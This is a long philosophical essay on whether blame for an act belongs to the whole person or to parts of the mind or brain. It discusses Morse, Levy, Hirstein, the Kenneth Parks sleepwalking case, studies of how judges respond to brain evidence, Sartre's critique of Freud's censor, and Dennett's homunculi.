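Stephen Morse, a law professor, defends a legal version of the holist's answer. In *Neuroscience and the Future of Personhood and Responsibility*, Morse (2011) imagines Collera, a 28-year-old who has been aggressive all his life. Driving a large SUV behind a slow vehicle on a narrow road, Collera honks and tailgates, and his passenger warns him of the risk. He announces that he is going to kill the other driver, drops back, floors the pedal and does so. A brain scan afterwards shows activity in his right frontal cortex linked to poor self-control. He also suffered severe abuse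 as a child and has a genetic profile that, together with such abuse, is associated with later antisocial conduct. Morse thinks that on these facts Collera apparently has no defence to murder.

Morse's reason is that legal rules can guide only creatures that can use them as reasons. The main condition for responsibility is therefore a general capacity for rationality, and the main excuse is the lack of it, as in young children and some people with mental disorders. Having a cause does not excuse an action, because everything people do has causes and nobody would then be responsible for anything. When a brain disorder excuses someone, the reason is the lost capacity, and a scan helps only if an expert can explain how it bears on whether the defendant acted, what he intended or what he was able to do. Morse holds that how much incapacity is enough is a moral and finally a legal question that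 no scan can settle.

Seizures and tumours excuse in different ways on this view. A spasm is not an act, because no desire or intention of the person explains it. The schoolteacher did act, and for reasons. Morse discusses addictions and sexual disorders as difficult cases of internal compulsion, because it is unclear why these people lack control when others with strong desires do not. His framework identifies what a court would have to find out about the schoolteacher, but it doesn't settle the case.

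Collera and the schoolteacher both have something unusual in the frontal cortex that goes with poor self-control, yet only the schoolteacher seems to have a claim to leniency. Pernu and Elzein distinguish interference with a brain's ordinary working from the neural states that simply are someone's desires and decisions. They want independent evidence that a person lost control before anyone cites a neural cause for it, and they think such evidence is possible in the schoolteacher's case. His doctors could compare him with and without the tumour. There is no such comparison for Collera, and his scan may only show what his bad temper looks like in the brain.

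Under Morse's principle, however, the source of an incapacity does not matter. If Collera were as unable to restrain himself as the schoolteacher was, he would have an equal excuse, with or without a tumour. He dropped back to build up speed, which suggests that he could still plan, but someone who cannot control his rage may also be able to plan well.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen go much further. They predict that as people learn how mechanical decisions are, separating the truly guilty from those who are "merely victims of neuronal circumstances" will come to seem pointless. Morse answers that the research they rely on does not show that beliefs and intentions have no effects. If they had none, there would be no agents, and nobody could be responsible. Even then, the brain would not be responsible instead of the person.

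### Does the control network bear the blame?

Morse doubts that neuroscience at present adds much to what lawyers already know about these capacities. In *Responsible Brains* (2018), William Hirstein, Katrina Sifferd and Tyler Fagan tie these capacities to the brain's cognitive control network, a set of connected areas that carry out *executive processes* such as planning, monitoring, sustaining attention and inhibiting impulses. They think a person is responsible for a harm when she has a minimal working set of these processes, she acted or failed to act, and the processes either played the appropriate role in causing the harm or should have played a role in preventing it.

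The distracted driver from the start of this report probably meets all three. Her network worked, and she should have been monitoring the junction. In *Neuroscience and Normativity* (2021), Hirstein treats negligence as executive activity that should have happened but did not. How serious it is depends on how obvious the need for attention was, how often the person has lapsed before, how likely attention was to prevent the harm, and how bad the outcome was. A tumour that disables inhibition could put someone below the minimum, so the conditions would no longer hold.

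Hirstein also replies to Morse's objection that neuroscientists depend on psychology to tell them what their findings mean. He describes a man who has just had a stroke in the orbitofrontal cortex and has not yet moved. Hirstein says we already know that the man will be less responsible for any harm he goes on to do, because he has lost much of his control. Morse seems right that we needed psychology to learn this, since doctors first had to see how earlier patients behaved after similar damage. But Hirstein is right that a scan can now reveal a lost capacity before the patient's behaviour does.

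It is harder to tell whether Hirstein thinks the control network bears responsibility or only grounds it, because his language supports both views. He writes that the executive processes are "ethical parts of us", which can do good or bad things as persons can. He also applies "should" to them, so that "people should stop themselves from hurting others" is a claim both about people and about how their inhibition should work. This *duplex* reading is his answer to Bennett and Hacker's objection that only whole persons can attend or plan. He says that ordinary claims about attention have truth conditions at both levels, so "Cara is attending to the spider" is true only if Cara behaves in a certain way and her attentional processes are operating properly.

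Hirstein's treatment of cases suggests that only the person bears responsibility, although the claim about ethical parts, read literally, would make the network a second bearer. He discusses an experiment in which an area of the prefrontal cortex became active when people resisted a piece of cake. If someone eats the cake and the area stays inactive, he says that *the subject* is culpable, because the area should have become active. He also says that the processes do things "that make us culpable", which describes them as a ground of our responsibility.

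Hirstein says that in obsessive-compulsive disorder, a woman's process of inhibition may switch on repeatedly in a way that she disowns and that conflicts with her values. In that case her inhibition activated, but she did not stop herself. If the network bore responsibility in its own right, her disowning its activity shouldn't matter. Hirstein thinks it matters because responsibility requires the right connections between the network, the person's values and her sense of who she is. Those connections are facts about the whole person, and they give a "should" about the network its moral force. So *Responsible Brains* is best read as a theory of what grounds responsibility, and a holist can accept most of it.

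### What judges do with brain evidence

If judges blamed biological causes instead of defendants, evidence of such a cause should lead them to acquit or to cut the sentence sharply. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case of aggravated battery by a man diagnosed with psychopathy. Either the prosecution or the defence presented the psychiatric evidence, and some judges also read expert testimony that a gene variant contributed to his psychopathy. The biological evidence reduced the average sentence from 13.93 years to 12.83 and raised the share of judges who listed mitigating factors from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent, but 86.7 per cent of judges still listed aggravating factors.

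Cutting the sentence by about eight per cent leaves most of the blame with the man rather than the gene. On Morse's principle, though, even that cut needs a justification, because the diagnosis was the same with and without the gene. Either the judges took the gene as a sign that the man had less control than the diagnosis alone suggested, or they treated a cause as an excuse.

Later studies found that the effect depends on the legal system. Fuss and colleagues (2015), in *Neurogenetic evidence in the courtroom*, ran a similar experiment with 372 German judges. Genetic evidence lowered their ratings of the offender's legal responsibility but did not change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the evidence, 23 per cent of judges ordered the offender into a psychiatric hospital, which can last much longer than a prison term, compared with about 6 per cent otherwise. Guillen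 Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, estimate that about 2 per cent of German judges responded to that survey, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues asked 317 German law students to rate an offender's legal responsibility for manslaughter from 1 (not at all responsible) to 3 (fully responsible). Students who read that the offender had a brain injury gave an average rating of 2.05, compared with 2.29 among those who read no biological explanation. A genetic explanation made no significant difference to these ratings, and neither explanation significantly changed prison sentences. For *Bio-behavioral scientific evidence alters judges' sentencing decision-making* (2024), Thomaidou and Berryessa interviewed 34 judges in the United States, who gave lighter sentences when there was psychiatric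 evidence and found brain disorders more mitigating than trauma.

The German results separate how much an offender is to blame from how dangerous he is, while a single prison term combines the two. A fault in the brain can make him less blameworthy but more dangerous, so the German judges were consistent when they rated an offender less responsible and sent him to a locked hospital. They still judged and confined the whole man, and treated his biology as a fact about him.

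## Why divide responsibility between conscious and automatic processes?

If a lack of control excuses a driver who runs a red light during a seizure, it is worth asking why it doesn't excuse one whose habits were doing the driving while she rehearsed an argument. The case for an excuse goes like this:

1. Automatic processes start and guide much of what people do.
2. A person is responsible only for what she controls.
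3. The control that matters for responsibility is conscious control.
4. So when an automatic process acts alone, the person does not control the result in the way that matters, and she is not responsible for it.

There is good evidence that automatic processes do a great deal. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) describes how psychologists came to accept that evaluation, problem solving and social behaviour can occur without conscious choice or guidance, a change the philosopher Neil Levy calls the "automaticity revolution". Most theorists accept that moral responsibility requires control, so the argument depends mainly on whether that control has to be conscious.

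Even if it does, the argument only limits which acts the driver is responsible for, and she is still the one responsible. The stronger claim that responsibility can be divided among a person's parts needs the further premise that the conscious system, rather than the person, exercises the control.

### Is a person one thing?

That premise would be easier to accept if people were less unified than they seem. The psychologist Greenwald (1982), in *Is Anyone in Charge?*, argues that psychologists wrongly take the unity of the person for granted. He proposes four partly independent subsystems, which he provisionally calls body, verbal, self and social. They store knowledge in different codes and have limited access to one another's knowledge, much as a computer may hold a file in a format that its operating system can't read.

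Suppose someone asks whether you are afraid of snakes, and you say no and believe it. Then he lets a harmless snake crawl along the arm of your chair, and you leap up. Greenwald thinks you may have been telling the truth. Your verbal knowledge included no fear of snakes, while your body reacted on separate knowledge. Asking whether you are *really* afraid is then like asking which single candidate a whole population of voters prefers. Greenwald thinks the question of whether someone discriminates by sex can likewise have separate answers for what she says and for how her body behaves.

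Greenwald also borrows Freud's comparison of the ego and the id to a rider and a horse, and imagines that the two can never part. The rider would learn to anticipate the horse, might come to think that she was willing its movements, and would readily explain them, often wrongly. Greenwald draws no conclusion about blame, though a reader might infer that the rider is responsible only for what she can make the horse do.

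His own examples count against the view that only the self system can be responsible. He thinks the self system can lose control of behaviour in a riot, where social control also fails, and in highly organised group activity such as military action, orchestral playing or driving in traffic. He says a lynch mob may contain both organisers and followers, who act in an organised way, and disorderly participants. On his definitions, the self system has lost control in all of them, so if only the self system could be responsible, nobody in the mob would be to blame for the killing.

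Keith Frankish offers a different kind of support by identifying Type 2 (deliberate) thinking with the personal level. In *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction* (2013), he compares Type 2 processes to singing, which the whole person does intentionally, and Type 1 (automatic) processes to pumping blood, which a subsystem does. On his account, Type 2 thinking consists largely of forming mental images, especially of speech. When a woman silently asks herself a question, her language system interprets the imagined words and their meaning goes out to many Type 1 systems, one of which may produce an answer. She can then put that answer into words and respond to it. Deliberate thought is slow and goes step by step because this process takes time and she can rehearse only one thing at once.

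A defender of the argument from control could say that what Type 1 processes do alone is no more the driver's action than her heartbeat is. But a process that is not itself an action can help to produce one. Nobody performs the processes that keep the driver balanced when she walks, yet walking is still something she does. Likewise, the processes that guided the steering may have belonged to subsystems even though she was the one who drove home.

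Frankish's account also makes the conscious system a poor candidate for blame. Type 2 thinking runs partly on cycles of Type 1 processing, and he concludes that it is at most a "virtual system", not a neural one. Type 2 thinking is something a person does. If someone silently plans an insult, we blame her for planning it, and it would be odd to blame the planning itself.

### Levy's consciousness thesis

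In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Levy argues in detail that responsibility requires consciousness. According to his *consciousness thesis*, a person is responsible for an action only if she is conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance, as she takes those facts to be. A man who steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow can be blameworthy even if its owner is rich and had thrown it away.

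Levy uses "consciousness" to mean the availability of information, and he leaves aside what experience feels like. Information counts as conscious when it is already guiding a person's behaviour and she could easily bring it to mind with ordinary cues and no leading questions. She needn't be conscious of every mental state that influences her, since nobody could meet that standard. Levy claims only that consciousness is necessary for responsibility, not that it is sufficient. He believes, for separate reasons to do with luck, that nobody ever deserves blame, but he expects the argument about consciousness to persuade more people.

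The argument begins with global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, conscious information reaches many of the brain's specialised systems at once, while unconscious information reaches far fewer.

Broadcasting lets information combine with the rest of what the person believes and cares about, a process Levy calls integration. If a driver is conscious that a light is red, that fact can combine with her knowledge that cyclists use the junction and her wish not to hurt anyone.

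Integration in turn makes behaviour flexible. Unconscious processes can produce complicated behaviour by running what Levy calls *action scripts*, sequences of movements practised until each triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. He describes a woman who took a sleeping drug, got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks. Afterwards she remembered nothing. Scripts respond only to the cues that learning has built into them. They can't use other information, even when the person would see its relevance at once if she were aware of it.

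Levy then argues that two leading accounts of what makes people responsible both require consciousness. On one account, a person is responsible for an action only if it expresses her evaluative stance, meaning her values, beliefs and commitments taken together. If a fact never reaches the workspace, she cannot assess it against those values, so an action that depends on it does not express them.

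On the other account, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend, responsibility requires *guidance control*. A person has this when the mechanism behind her action is moderately reasons-responsive, meaning that it regularly recognises reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and would lead her to act differently in response to at least some of them. Levy thinks action scripts recognise too few reasons to qualify. He sets aside Libet's experiments, which concern whether consciousness starts each movement, because he is interested in whether consciously weighing reasons affects what people do.

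Levy accepts that a habitual action can meet his condition if the person was conscious of its goal while acquiring the habit, and the driver deliberately learned to drive. But she was never conscious of going through this red light, so on his view she is not directly responsible for it, and any blame must trace back to an earlier moment.

### Kenneth Parks

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from the couch where he had fallen asleep, put on his shoes and jacket and drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He strangled his father-in-law into unconsciousness and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Then he drove to a police station, said he thought he had killed people, and apparently only then noticed the severe wounds to his own hands.

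Parks had been under extreme stress, but he got on well with his in-laws and had no motive. He and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, and two overnight recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal. The jury acquitted him, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Levy says that if Parks was sleepwalking, he was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. He never weighed these facts against his beliefs, commitments or goals, so the attack did not express his evaluative stance. Parks responded to some features of his surroundings, since he followed the roads. Levy allows that this may amount to weak reasons-responsiveness, meaning that some reason would have stopped him in some possible situation. But guidance control requires a regular pattern of responsiveness to reasons, which an automatic script lacks.

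King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, agree that Parks was not responsible, but for a different reason. Sleepwalking happens in the deepest stages of non-REM sleep. During it, pathways between the thalamus and the motor areas are active, but most of the rest of the cortex is shut down, including the prefrontal areas used to make decisions, and so are most of the networks that evaluate things. They argue that the killing bypassed Parks's values and his capacity to decide, and that a lack of consciousness alone would not have excused him.

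Deep sleep removes both awareness and evaluation, so the Parks case can't show which of the two the excuse depends on. Cases in which evaluation or control continues without awareness are a better test.

### Control without consciousness

Suhler and Churchland (2009), in *Control: Conscious and Otherwise*, argue that nonconscious control is common. They are responding to what they call the Frail Control hypothesis, which they associate with the philosopher John Doris. On this hypothesis, trivial features of a situation often steer people without their knowledge, so people control, and are responsible for, much less than we assume. In one well-known experiment, passers-by who had just found a dime were 22 times more likely than others to help a woman who had dropped some papers.

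Suhler and Churchland reply that an influence can be unconscious without removing control. Skilled people attend to their larger aim and to unexpected hazards, and leave the intermediate steps to automatic processes. If something interrupts a person during an important task, thoughts of the task keep intruding until she resumes it, which suggests that unconscious processes keep the goal active.

On this account, control is defined by the state of the brain. The areas and pathways that support control must be intact and regulating behaviour as they do in clear cases of control. The chemicals these structures depend on must also be at workable levels, though many combinations of levels will do. Finding a dime leaves a person well within these limits, but extreme fear can push her outside them.

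In a published reply, Levy objects that this is control in the psychologist's sense, in which a process pursues a goal and resists disturbance. He holds that responsibility requires what he calls *freedom-level control*. An unconscious process could efficiently pursue a goal that reflects a racist association the person consciously rejects. Only some of her mechanisms would then have shaped the action, so it might not express who she is.

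Another commenter, Jorgen Hansen, pointed out that unconscious mechanisms also control heart rate and body temperature, and nobody is responsible for those. This is a difficulty for Suhler and Churchland, who need a way to pick out the kind of control that matters for blame. Their criterion for the brain isn't enough on its own, because they propose to find the normal range by looking at uncontroversial examples of controlled behaviour. So we would have to know which behaviour people control in the relevant sense before we could use the brain to identify it.

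They have a better answer to Levy's description of unconscious mechanisms as subpersonal. They say that calling a process subpersonal because it is unconscious assumes that the person is limited to her conscious thinking. They propose that the agent is a unified whole that includes both conscious and unconscious processes. Levy could accept that, since he also describes unconscious mechanisms as part of the agent. He objects that in unconscious control, one part of the agent guides her behavior without input from the rest.

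The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests that people often exercise conscious control in advance. A tennis player thinks about how to answer an approach shot and practises until she no longer has to think. Her automatic return then carries out a decision she made earlier. Levy can also accept this, given his account of how people acquire habits. The remaining dispute is about automatic behaviour that the person never consciously approved, such as passing the red light.

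### Could the conscious system be the one to blame?

Levy treats the person, not the conscious system, as the bearer of responsibility. He writes that conscious deliberation reflects "the entire person", because the workspace lets all her mechanisms, conscious and unconscious, contribute to the decision. In this report's terms, Levy makes consciousness part of the ground of responsibility because it brings the whole person into what she does.

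Thomas Nadelhoffer comes closer to the stronger claim in his comment on Suhler and Churchland. He argues that if we associate the moral agent with the conscious self, and the conscious self controls less than we thought, then it is unclear why our notion of moral agency shouldn't shrink to match. Suhler and Churchland reject the "if" part of this argument. In the same discussion, the psychologist Roy Baumeister observes that people punish the whole person for a misdeed, not "an unconscious subroutine". This doesn't show that they are right to do so, though it is hard to see how a prison could hold only the conscious part of someone.

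A defender of the stronger claim might combine the argument from control with McMahan's view that each of us is the conscious part of an organism. But McMahan's conscious part is a set of brain regions, and the same regions may carry out both conscious and unconscious processes. The combination also wouldn't divide blame between two systems, because the conscious part would bear all of it.

### Does integration need consciousness?

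Levy's argument could fail even if only the person bears responsibility, because it depends on two empirical claims. The first is that guidance control requires integration. Chandra Sripada disputes this, arguing that people have enough separate motivational systems to respond to reasons in the required way without integration. The second is that only consciousness integrates information, which Mudrik and colleagues disputed in 2011. Hatcher (2022) sets out both objections in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*.

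Much of the evidence for complex unconscious processing comes from *continuous flash suppression*. Experimenters show a faint image to one eye while flashing high-contrast patterns into the other, which keeps the person from seeing the image, and then test whether it affects her anyway. Researchers using the method have reported that people can analyse natural scenes, process language and do arithmetic without awareness. But *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* (2016) notes that other researchers failed to replicate several of these findings. *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing* (2023) describes results in the field as remarkably heterogeneous, and those from this method as arguably the most varied. The evidence against Levy's second claim is therefore weaker than it first appeared, although failed replications do not show that unconscious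 integration is impossible.

Hatcher tries to show that blame requires consciousness, without relying on these findings. He starts from a minimal kind of control, in which something represents a reason and responds to it. Chimpanzees have this control when they detect a rival's motives and attack, and perhaps even automatic doors have it. Since only persons can be blameworthy, he argues, blame must require a way of exercising this control that only persons have. He takes persons to be rational beings, capable of slow, deliberate reasoning. He concludes that the reason must be available to such reasoning, which is what he means by the person being conscious of it.

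The argument gives the right result for Parks even if unconscious processes integrated everything around him, because nothing was available to his reasoning. It also avoids a flaw in Levy's version. Suppose the man who takes the widow's bag does so only because he unconsciously wants to impress his dead father, and his belief that she is poor makes the theft harder for him. He fails Levy's condition because that belief doesn't motivate the theft, but he still seems blameworthy. Hatcher requires only that the person act because of a reason he is conscious of or in spite of one, and the thief acts in spite of his belief that the widow is poor.

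An opponent could say that persons differ from other animals in the reasons they can represent. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think people must grow up among other people to acquire moral concepts, but can then respond to moral reasons unconsciously, as a trained quarterback throws a brilliant last-minute pass. Hatcher replies that these concepts would have to be simple enough for almost everyone yet too hard for any chimpanzee, and that we have no independent reason to expect this. His reply is fair, but his own argument depends heavily on identifying persons by their capacity for deliberate reasoning. Someone who thinks the quarterback's pass also shows what is distinctive about people has little reason to accept this.

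### How much responsibility would be left?

If responsibility requires consciousness, people may be responsible for much less than we suppose. Levy excuses sleepwalkers, and he excuses people for the effects of biases they are unaware of. He does not excuse people whose circumstances merely sway them. In an experiment on Princeton seminarians, only 10 per cent of those in a hurry stopped for a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing, compared with 63 per cent of those who had time. Levy says that the hurry biased the seminarians' assessment of the situation, but that they still knew what they were doing and could assess it against their values.

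*If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible* (Caruso, 2015) accepts Levy's thesis and argues that it excuses many of these people too. In one of Caruso's examples, participants made sentences out of jumbled words and could report that they had finished only by interrupting a conversation. Of those given words about rudeness, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 38 per cent of a control group and 16 per cent of those given polite words. In another, Israeli judges granted parole in about 65 per cent of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end, and the rate returned to 65 per cent after a food break. Caruso thinks that tired judges fell back on refusal without knowing it and that, like a biased recruiter, they assessed only the legal reasons they believed they were acting on.

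Someone who interrupts a conversation usually knows that he is interrupting, and the interruption is what makes the act rude. Levy requires awareness of the facts that make an act wrong, not of its causes, so he can still hold the interrupter responsible. But refusing parole isn't wrong in itself. If a refusal was unfair because tiredness decided it, the judge was unaware of the fact that made it unfair, and Levy seems committed to excusing him.

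As Caruso says, the number of excuses that would follow is an empirical question. The evidence looks weaker than it did in 2015, because attempts to repeat well-known experiments on priming and mental depletion have often failed. Critics also point out that the Israeli cases did not come up in random order. Baumeister adds that most situational effects "just shift the odds slightly".

### Evaluation without awareness

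King and Carruthers avoid Caruso's conclusion by denying that responsibility requires consciousness. They think consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it, because people also evaluate things unconsciously. As evidence, they cite research on attention. One brain network keeps attention on a person's current goals, while another monitors what she is not attending to and checks it against her values and standing goals. Competition between the two explains why she may suddenly hear her own name across a noisy party. Whether something becomes conscious therefore depends partly on an unconscious judgement of how much it matters.

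The driver may never have registered the red light, in which case there was nothing to evaluate. Or she may have registered it unconsciously, but the argument with her colleague won the competition for her attention. King and Carruthers would say that in the second case, her failure to notice reflects her judgement about what mattered.

Levy could answer that an evaluation by one network does not amount to an evaluation by the person. King and Carruthers themselves say that losing a competition for attention shows only how something was weighed against the person's goals at that moment. A driver who cares deeply about cyclists could still miss a traffic light once. Missing the same light every week would be stronger evidence of her priorities.

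King and Carruthers also agree with Levy that conscious reflection brings in more of a person's beliefs and values than a snap decision does, and they conclude that reflection often affects how much blame someone deserves. A man who works out which words will hurt his wife most is more to blame than one who snaps at her in the same words after a hard day, but both are to blame. This seems right, and it is a problem for the argument from control. Even if the second man's words express only part of what he values, that is a better reason to reduce his blame than to excuse him entirely.

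They draw a similar conclusion about criminal law, which usually treats someone as reckless if she is aware of a risk and ignores it, and as negligent if she is unaware of it but should have noticed. They think a person who registers a risk unconsciously, but gives it too little weight for it to reach awareness, seems to fall somewhere in between. In practice it would be hard to show that the driver belonged in this category, because she could honestly tell a court only that she didn't see the light, whether she had registered it unconsciously or not at all.

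## Does blaming a part of the mind treat it as a small person?

Suppose someone blames the driver's conscious system for running the red light, because it kept rehearsing the argument when it should have been watching the road. This makes the conscious system sound much like a driver who chose what to think about, neglected something important and now deserves reproach. Philosophers call a small person imagined inside the head a *homunculus*, Latin for "little man". They often object that a theory implicitly relies on one, but they can mean different things by this, and an answer to one version of the objection may not answer another.

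### Regress, explanation and blame

The philosopher Don Collins Reed, writing for the AME Network, recalls learning as a boy that the eyes project an upside-down image onto the back of the head, and that the brain then turns the image the right way up and interprets it. On this account, someone in the head must look at the picture, and that viewer would need a smaller viewer inside his own head. Neuroscientists laugh at such stories, Reed says, but V. S. Ramachandran has compared the brain to a chief executive who delegates tasks to people in different offices.

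The *regress form* of the objection applies the same reasoning to decisions:

1. The driver decides something only because a part of her, such as an executive system, decides it.
2. That part decides in the same sense as she does.
3. So the part decides only because a part of it decides, and so on without end.

Nobody has infinitely many deciders in her head, so the explanation must have gone wrong somewhere. A theorist could say that the executive system decides without a further decider inside it. But then the *explanatory form* of the objection applies. If the executive system can do that, the driver could have done it too, and appealing to the system has explained nothing. Principia Cybernetica, an online project on the theory of control systems, makes this complaint about the idea of the mind as a control centre. We wanted to know how a person reasons, and the answer assumes a smaller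 mind that already reasons.

The *moral form* is about blame. When the cyclist blames the driver, he assumes that she had a reason to stop and could have recognised it. He also expects her to be able to answer him. She can explain herself, feel guilty and apologise. The habit system that steered the car can do none of this, so blaming it makes sense only if we imagine it as a small person who could. This would be true even if scientists could fully explain how the habit system works without a homunculus.

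Some of these requirements are easier to defend than others. Some psychopaths apparently feel no guilt, yet the judges in the experiment described earlier still blamed one for committing battery. People also blame the dead, who can't answer anyone. A defender of the moral form can drop the demand for guilt and insist only that whatever we blame was able to grasp reasons at the time of the act.

Moral blame doesn't require an individual human target either. Stairs (2007), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, points out that his academic department deliberates and acts, and that members who disagree accept its decisions. He thinks people can hold the department responsible for what it does, but not a random collection of professors. The department can also consider a complaint and change its policy in response. So we can't rule out blaming a subsystem just because it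 isn't a human being. But the department grasps reasons through its members, who are people, and the habit system has no such members.

### Sartre's argument against the censor

Freud's theory of dreams includes a *censor*, which stands between unconscious wishes and consciousness and disguises the wishes that the person would find unacceptable. In *A General Introduction to Psychoanalysis*, Freud warned his audience not to picture the censor as a stern little man living in a chamber of the brain. He said the word was only a convenient name for a relation between mental forces. Jean-Paul Sartre argued in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that the theory still requires such a little man.

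Sartre starts with the liar, who knows the truth and hides it from someone else. A woman who lies to herself would have to know the truth to hide it, and not know it in order to be deceived. Freud seems to remove the contradiction by putting the knowledge in one part of her mind and the ignorance in another. In *A Dispositional Account of Self-Deception*, Du Plessis (2023) says Sartre's main objection is that self-deception requires awareness of incompatible beliefs, and that Freud obscured this by splitting the self.

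To show this, Sartre considers what psychoanalysts call *resistance*. As the analyst gets closer to the truth, the patient may refuse to talk, make up dreams or abandon the treatment. Something in her seems to have noticed that the truth is near and to be trying to keep it hidden. Sartre asks what part of her this could be:

- The conscious ego doesn't know the truth. It has to guess at the meaning of the patient's behaviour just as the analyst does, so it can't tell that he is getting close. It is also usually the ego that decided to have the treatment.
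- The repressed wish is trying to reach consciousness, so it has no reason to resist an analyst who is helping it to get there.
- That leaves the censor, which alone knows what it is holding back.

The censor must be able to tell wishes apart, because it lets hunger and acceptable sexual desires through. It must also understand the analyst's questions well enough to see where they lead. Sartre holds that nothing can know something without being aware of knowing it, so on his view the censor is aware of the wish precisely in order not to be aware of it. The theory was supposed to explain self-deception, but it now relies on a censor that deceives itself.

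Sartre's argument is mainly an example of the explanatory form, but it leads to a regress if a Freudian repeats the solution by dividing the censor into a part that knows about the wish and a part that doesn't. The Freudian would then need a second censor to keep those parts separate.

The most doubtful step is the claim that knowing requires awareness of knowing. A spam filter separates acceptable messages from unacceptable ones without being aware of anything. The censor might similarly turn the patient's attention away from whatever makes her anxious, much as someone with a sore tooth chews on the other side without thinking about it. The censor wouldn't have to know what the wish was about, and no part of her would be deceiving itself.

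Whether a mechanism as simple as a spam filter can explain a patient's resistance depends on how much understanding the resistance takes. Changing an uncomfortable subject takes little, but inventing a dream that will mislead a particular analyst takes a lot. If patients really do things like that without knowing it, a mechanism that simple can't explain it.

Sartre also complains that Freud has given us a lie without a liar. The patient isn't lying, because she doesn't know the truth, and neither is a mechanism that merely steers her away from anxiety. Someone who wants to blame the censor needs it to know what it is doing, and Sartre's argument targets that version of the censor.

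### Freud on responsibility for dreams

Freud divided the mind but did not divide responsibility among its parts. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), he quotes a writer named Haffner, who thought that nobody is responsible for their dreams, because our thoughts and will lose their hold on reality in sleep. In an early example of tracing, Haffner made an exception for dreamers who bring sinful dreams on indirectly, and thought people had a duty to cleanse their minds before going to bed.

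Freud wrote in a short note of 1925 that people obviously have to hold themselves responsible for the evil impulses in their dreams, because a dream is part of the dreamer's own being unless alien spirits inspired it. Someone might protest that what is unconscious and repressed in him is not his "ego", his organised, mostly conscious self. Freud replied that the impulse is in him and sometimes also acts through him.

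Freud concedes that in his theory the impulse belongs to the *id*, the source of a person's drives, and not to the ego. But he holds that the ego develops out of the id and forms a single biological unit with it, and that trying to separate them for any practical purpose would be hopeless. He leaves lawyers to construct an artificial responsibility, limited to the ego, for social purposes, and doubts that its consequences would fit with human feeling.

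Freud's choice between the dreamer and alien spirits leaves out possibilities such as reduced blame. No spirits were responsible for the schoolteacher's urges, but his tumour was still a reason to blame him less. The fact that an impulse is part of someone shows, at most, that nobody else is responsible for it, which leaves open how much blame he deserves.

This matters less if Freud means that the dreamer should acknowledge the impulse and deal with it, not that the dreamer deserves punishment for it. In 1900 he said that a Roman emperor was wrong to execute a man for dreaming of killing him. The 1925 note supports the claim that the whole person bears responsibility, but does little to explain why.

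Freud's patients sometimes divided themselves more sharply than his theory did. *Self to Self* (Velleman, 2020) discusses one of them, the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. He often had thoughts of harm coming to his father but insisted that they were merely "trains of thought". He also told Freud about a criminal act "whose author he did not recognize as himself", although he clearly remembered committing it.

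Freud traced the man's illness to the repression of his hatred, and Velleman concludes that he should have accepted the hostility as part of himself. One case history is weak evidence about what makes people ill, and disowning a feeling could be unhealthy even if the feeling were foreign. The patient remembered committing the act himself, which is a better reason to think there was only one culprit.

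### Dennett's simpler and simpler parts

Daniel Dennett thinks that a theory of the mind can use homunculi as long as each is less clever than whatever it helps to explain. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes his 1978 account of how a programmer might design a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer starts by dividing the computer into subsystems with jobs such as evaluating, remembering and overseeing, which are plainly homunculi. The programmer then divides each into smaller, less clever homunculi, until those left only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

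A capacity like the driver's ability to notice traffic lights might divide in a similar way. One part could find bright spots, another could classify their colour, and a third could check whether they are where a traffic light would be. None of these parts notices traffic lights. The part that classifies colour might do so by comparing signals from different kinds of cell in the retina, and those cells need no idea of colour.

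This answers the regress form by rejecting its second premise. The parts don't decide or notice things in the same sense as the person does, so they don't need similar parts of their own. Nizami (2017) argues in *Reductionism ad absurdum* that Dennett hasn't escaped the regress, because a homunculus reading the signals in the brain would need a brain to coordinate its abilities, and that brain would contain another homunculus. That is true of a homunculus with a person's range of abilities, but something that only picks the larger of two numbers doesn't need a brain.

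Dennett has since changed his mind about where the hierarchy ends. He had pictured neurons as obedient clerks, but now thinks they compete for energy, raw materials and influence over other neurons. He says he stopped the regress "at least one step too early". *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes his more recent view that the regress ends inside the neurons, with truly mindless parts such as the proteins that move material around.

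Gessell and De Brigard think the change causes a different problem. Psychologists start with a person's abilities and divide them into simpler ones, while neuroscientists start with neurons and work up to networks. If neurons pursue goals of their own, the two hierarchies may not meet. This is a difficulty for Dennett's answer to the explanatory form, because the theory has to show how the mindless parts at the bottom produce the abilities at the top. A diagram with a box marked "executive" explains a decision only if someone can eventually say what happens in the box.

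Dennett's hierarchy does not answer the moral form of the objection, and near the bottom it makes the objection stronger. It stops the regress by giving the parts at each lower level fewer of a person's abilities, and the ability to grasp reasons is among those lost. A neuron may "want" energy in some sense, but Dennett says that "if individual neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot". Nobody could sensibly resent a neuron for gaining influence at its neighbours' expense.

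The parts near the top of the hierarchy are harder to rule out as targets of blame. In remarks published by Big Think, Dennett says that the sub-agencies that make up a person have their own agendas and, you might say, their own beliefs and desires. A part one level below the person might keep many of her abilities, though the hierarchy doesn't determine which. But a dog also has beliefs and desires, and most people don't think it is morally responsible for stealing a sausage. So a sub-agency with its own agenda might still not be something we can blame.

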